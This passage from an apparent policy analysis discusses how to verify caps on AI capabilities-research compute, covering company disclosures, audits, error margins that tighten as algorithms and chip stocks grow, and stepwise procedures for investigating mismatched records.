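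The company would then convert all chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. If it counted a new chip as three H100s when the chip did the work of four, a quarter of that chip's capacity would be missing from the accounts, so the company would have to publish its conversion ratios. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work, and the company would estimate how much compute sat idle.

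It might publish the totals every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate, and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities research, selected at random in proportion to their compute. If 10 percent of that compute were really capabilities work, there would be a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) that the 30 included at least one mislabelled project. If the share were 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent. A reader would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled.

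An independent auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland divides the task into confirming that the compute the auditor can see went to the stated uses, and confirming that there is no other compute. The links in the log help with the first part, because an auditor can follow an AI agent from its instructions to the research jobs it launched. The auditor needs an inventory of the company's chips, including rented ones, for the second part.

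### Why the basic version is too weak

The log comes from the company's own software, and a cap on research gives the company a strong reason to falsify it, so Dean and Larsen consider the baseline too weak to verify a slowdown. They worry especially about compute outside the company's accounts and capabilities work under another label. Neither requires an outright lie, because a manager under pressure to meet the cap can choose the more convenient category each time, until the published figure means little.

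Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies state explicitly that they are doing neither, and publish the disclosures where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that companies must publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and moving later to financial reports or a federal rule. They argue that with auditing measures beyond the baseline, the error would stay at about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to cheat. This figure is an estimate that nobody has yet measured in a trial at a real company. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they consider the problem urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any single detail.

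The system also assumes that the auditor can rely on the law. A state that colludes with its companies could order them to keep two sets of records. The auditor would then need network taps and power meters to confirm the totals, and could use on-chip certificates to confirm which code and data each job used. Whether to label a job "capabilities" would still be a matter of judgement.

Auditors would face similar problems under other rules. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo compare a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research with a "deployment lag", which lets developers use a model for AI research only once it is a certain number of months old. They find the cap about as good as the lag or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. To verify a lag, elifland points out, an auditor must separate internal from external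 use and make sure the company isn't covertly using a model it sells to customers for its own research.

### What 6 percent could do

Dean and Larsen give an example of a company that now uses 66 percent of its compute for capabilities. They estimate that capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. If the 6 percent error is a share of all compute, a company that exploited the full error could use 21 percent for capabilities instead of 15, or 1.4 times as much as an honest rival of the same size.

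Progress does not rise in proportion to compute. Larsen reports an estimate that ten times less compute for research would make the intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80 percent confidence range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for smaller changes, then

speed ∝ compute^0.78, because 10^0.78 ≈ 6.

The cheat would progress 1.4^0.78 ≈ 1.3 times as fast as its rival and be between three and four months ahead after a year. The low and high ends of Larsen's range give speed advantages of 20 and 36 percent.

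The error matters more if the agreement forbids all capabilities research. The cheater would keep 6 of its original 66 percent, or one-eleventh of its compute, and would progress at about 15 percent of its earlier speed while everyone else stood still. By this estimate, the hidden 6 percent adds about 1.6 times as much progress under a complete ban as on top of a 15 percent cap.

The amount of compute in that 6 percent depends on the size of the company. For a developer with the equivalent of two million H100s, ten times the fleet in the earlier example, 6 percent could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 24 days, compared with eight months for 6 percent of the smaller fleet.

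### A fixed margin gets more dangerous

A tolerance that is harmless when an agreement starts may become dangerous within a few years. If C is the compute needed for a dangerous model and S is what the monitored chips can deliver in a year, a cheater must hide a fraction C / S of the chips' yearly compute. That fraction shrinks over time because better algorithms lower C and a growing stock of chips raises S.

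Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-modelling performance was halving about every eight months. Progress may be faster now. Pachocki's graph shows that pre-training loss, the error that perplexity expresses, has improved much faster over the past year or so, which Larsen and colleagues call a remarkable acceleration. Loss also falls when developers use more compute or data, so the graph does not show how much of the improvement came from algorithms. Larsen considers the current rate of software progress the main uncertainty in estimating how much a reduction in compute would slow AI development.

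The stock of chips has also grown quickly. Nvidia was expected to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024, compared with the 100 million H100-equivalents that Cankaya expects worldwide by 2027. A country whose stock only doubles each year would be growing slowly by comparison. Even so, a country that starts with a million H100s and runs them at 40 percent of peak speed would see the tolerable error collapse:

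| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the same capability | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Monitored chips | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| Share of a year's compute to hide | 0.8% | 0.14% | 0.025% |

Verification would have to become 32 times as precise in two years to give the same protection. A margin of 6 percent is already too wide in the first column. So is 5.9 percent, the lowest ceiling for hidden work that Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated from power measurements. On-chip counting could start with a smaller margin, but the same trend would apply.

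Governments can slow the trend as well as improve their instruments. Lifland argues that a rule that only delays training runs leads to a "software overhang", a stock of better algorithms that developers have found but not yet used. The overhang could cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumes, and other countries could steal the algorithms in the meantime. Better algorithms would also let a cheat do more with hidden compute. Limits on research compute and chip production would therefore help keep a given margin of error tolerable for longer, though neither would reverse progress already made.

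### Cheating or malfunction

Even with better instruments, a verifier could not tell why a record failed to match. Suppose tests before the agreement show that faulty hardware and software bugs cause a mismatch in one of every 100,000 recomputed requests. A verifier that checks 3,000 requests a day should then expect about 11 mismatches a year from these faults. If it finds 25, chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because an honest prover would have that many in only about one year in 5,000. If it finds 13, two of them might be violations, but the verifier could not tell from the count.

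The distribution of mismatches can be more informative than their total number. If a data centre has 1,000 groups of servers and faults strike them at random, three of 11 mismatches will come from the same group less than once in 5,000 years. Such a cluster suggests a cause specific to those machines. It may be a defective part or a deliberate change, and the verifier has to examine the machines to find out.

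For a request that does not match, the series of investigations that Cankaya proposed might run as follows:

1. Both sides repeat the calculation several times on different hardware. A temporary memory error in the first check will not recur.
2. The prover supplies the other requests in the batch and the state of the server, and both sides test for known bugs.
3. The verifier draws a larger sample from the same machines and the same period.
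4. Inspectors remove the machines for examination and question the staff who ran them.

Each step reveals more of the prover's secrets, so an honest prover wants to stop early, and a malicious verifier could raise false alarms to learn more. The agreement could limit how many investigations the verifier may take to the last step each year. It also needs deadlines, because delay benefits a prover that is cheating. If the prover refuses a step, Baker and colleagues suggest treating the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The verifier can then act without first proving what the prover was hiding.

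On-chip mechanisms need the same procedure, because a chip that cannot produce a valid certificate may be broken or may have been tampered with. Company disclosures are even more ambiguous, because two reasonable people can classify the same experiment differently. Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure list the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. They also warn that people inside a company could conspire without its leaders' knowledge, so proof that someone intended to cheat may not show that the company or the state intended to.

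Some cases will still be unresolved at the last step. The parties can agree beforehand on what happens then, such as requiring the prover to shut down the affected machines until it can explain the mismatch. Under such a rule, neither government has to accuse the other, and an honest prover loses some computing time while a dishonest one loses the use of the machines it was cheating with.
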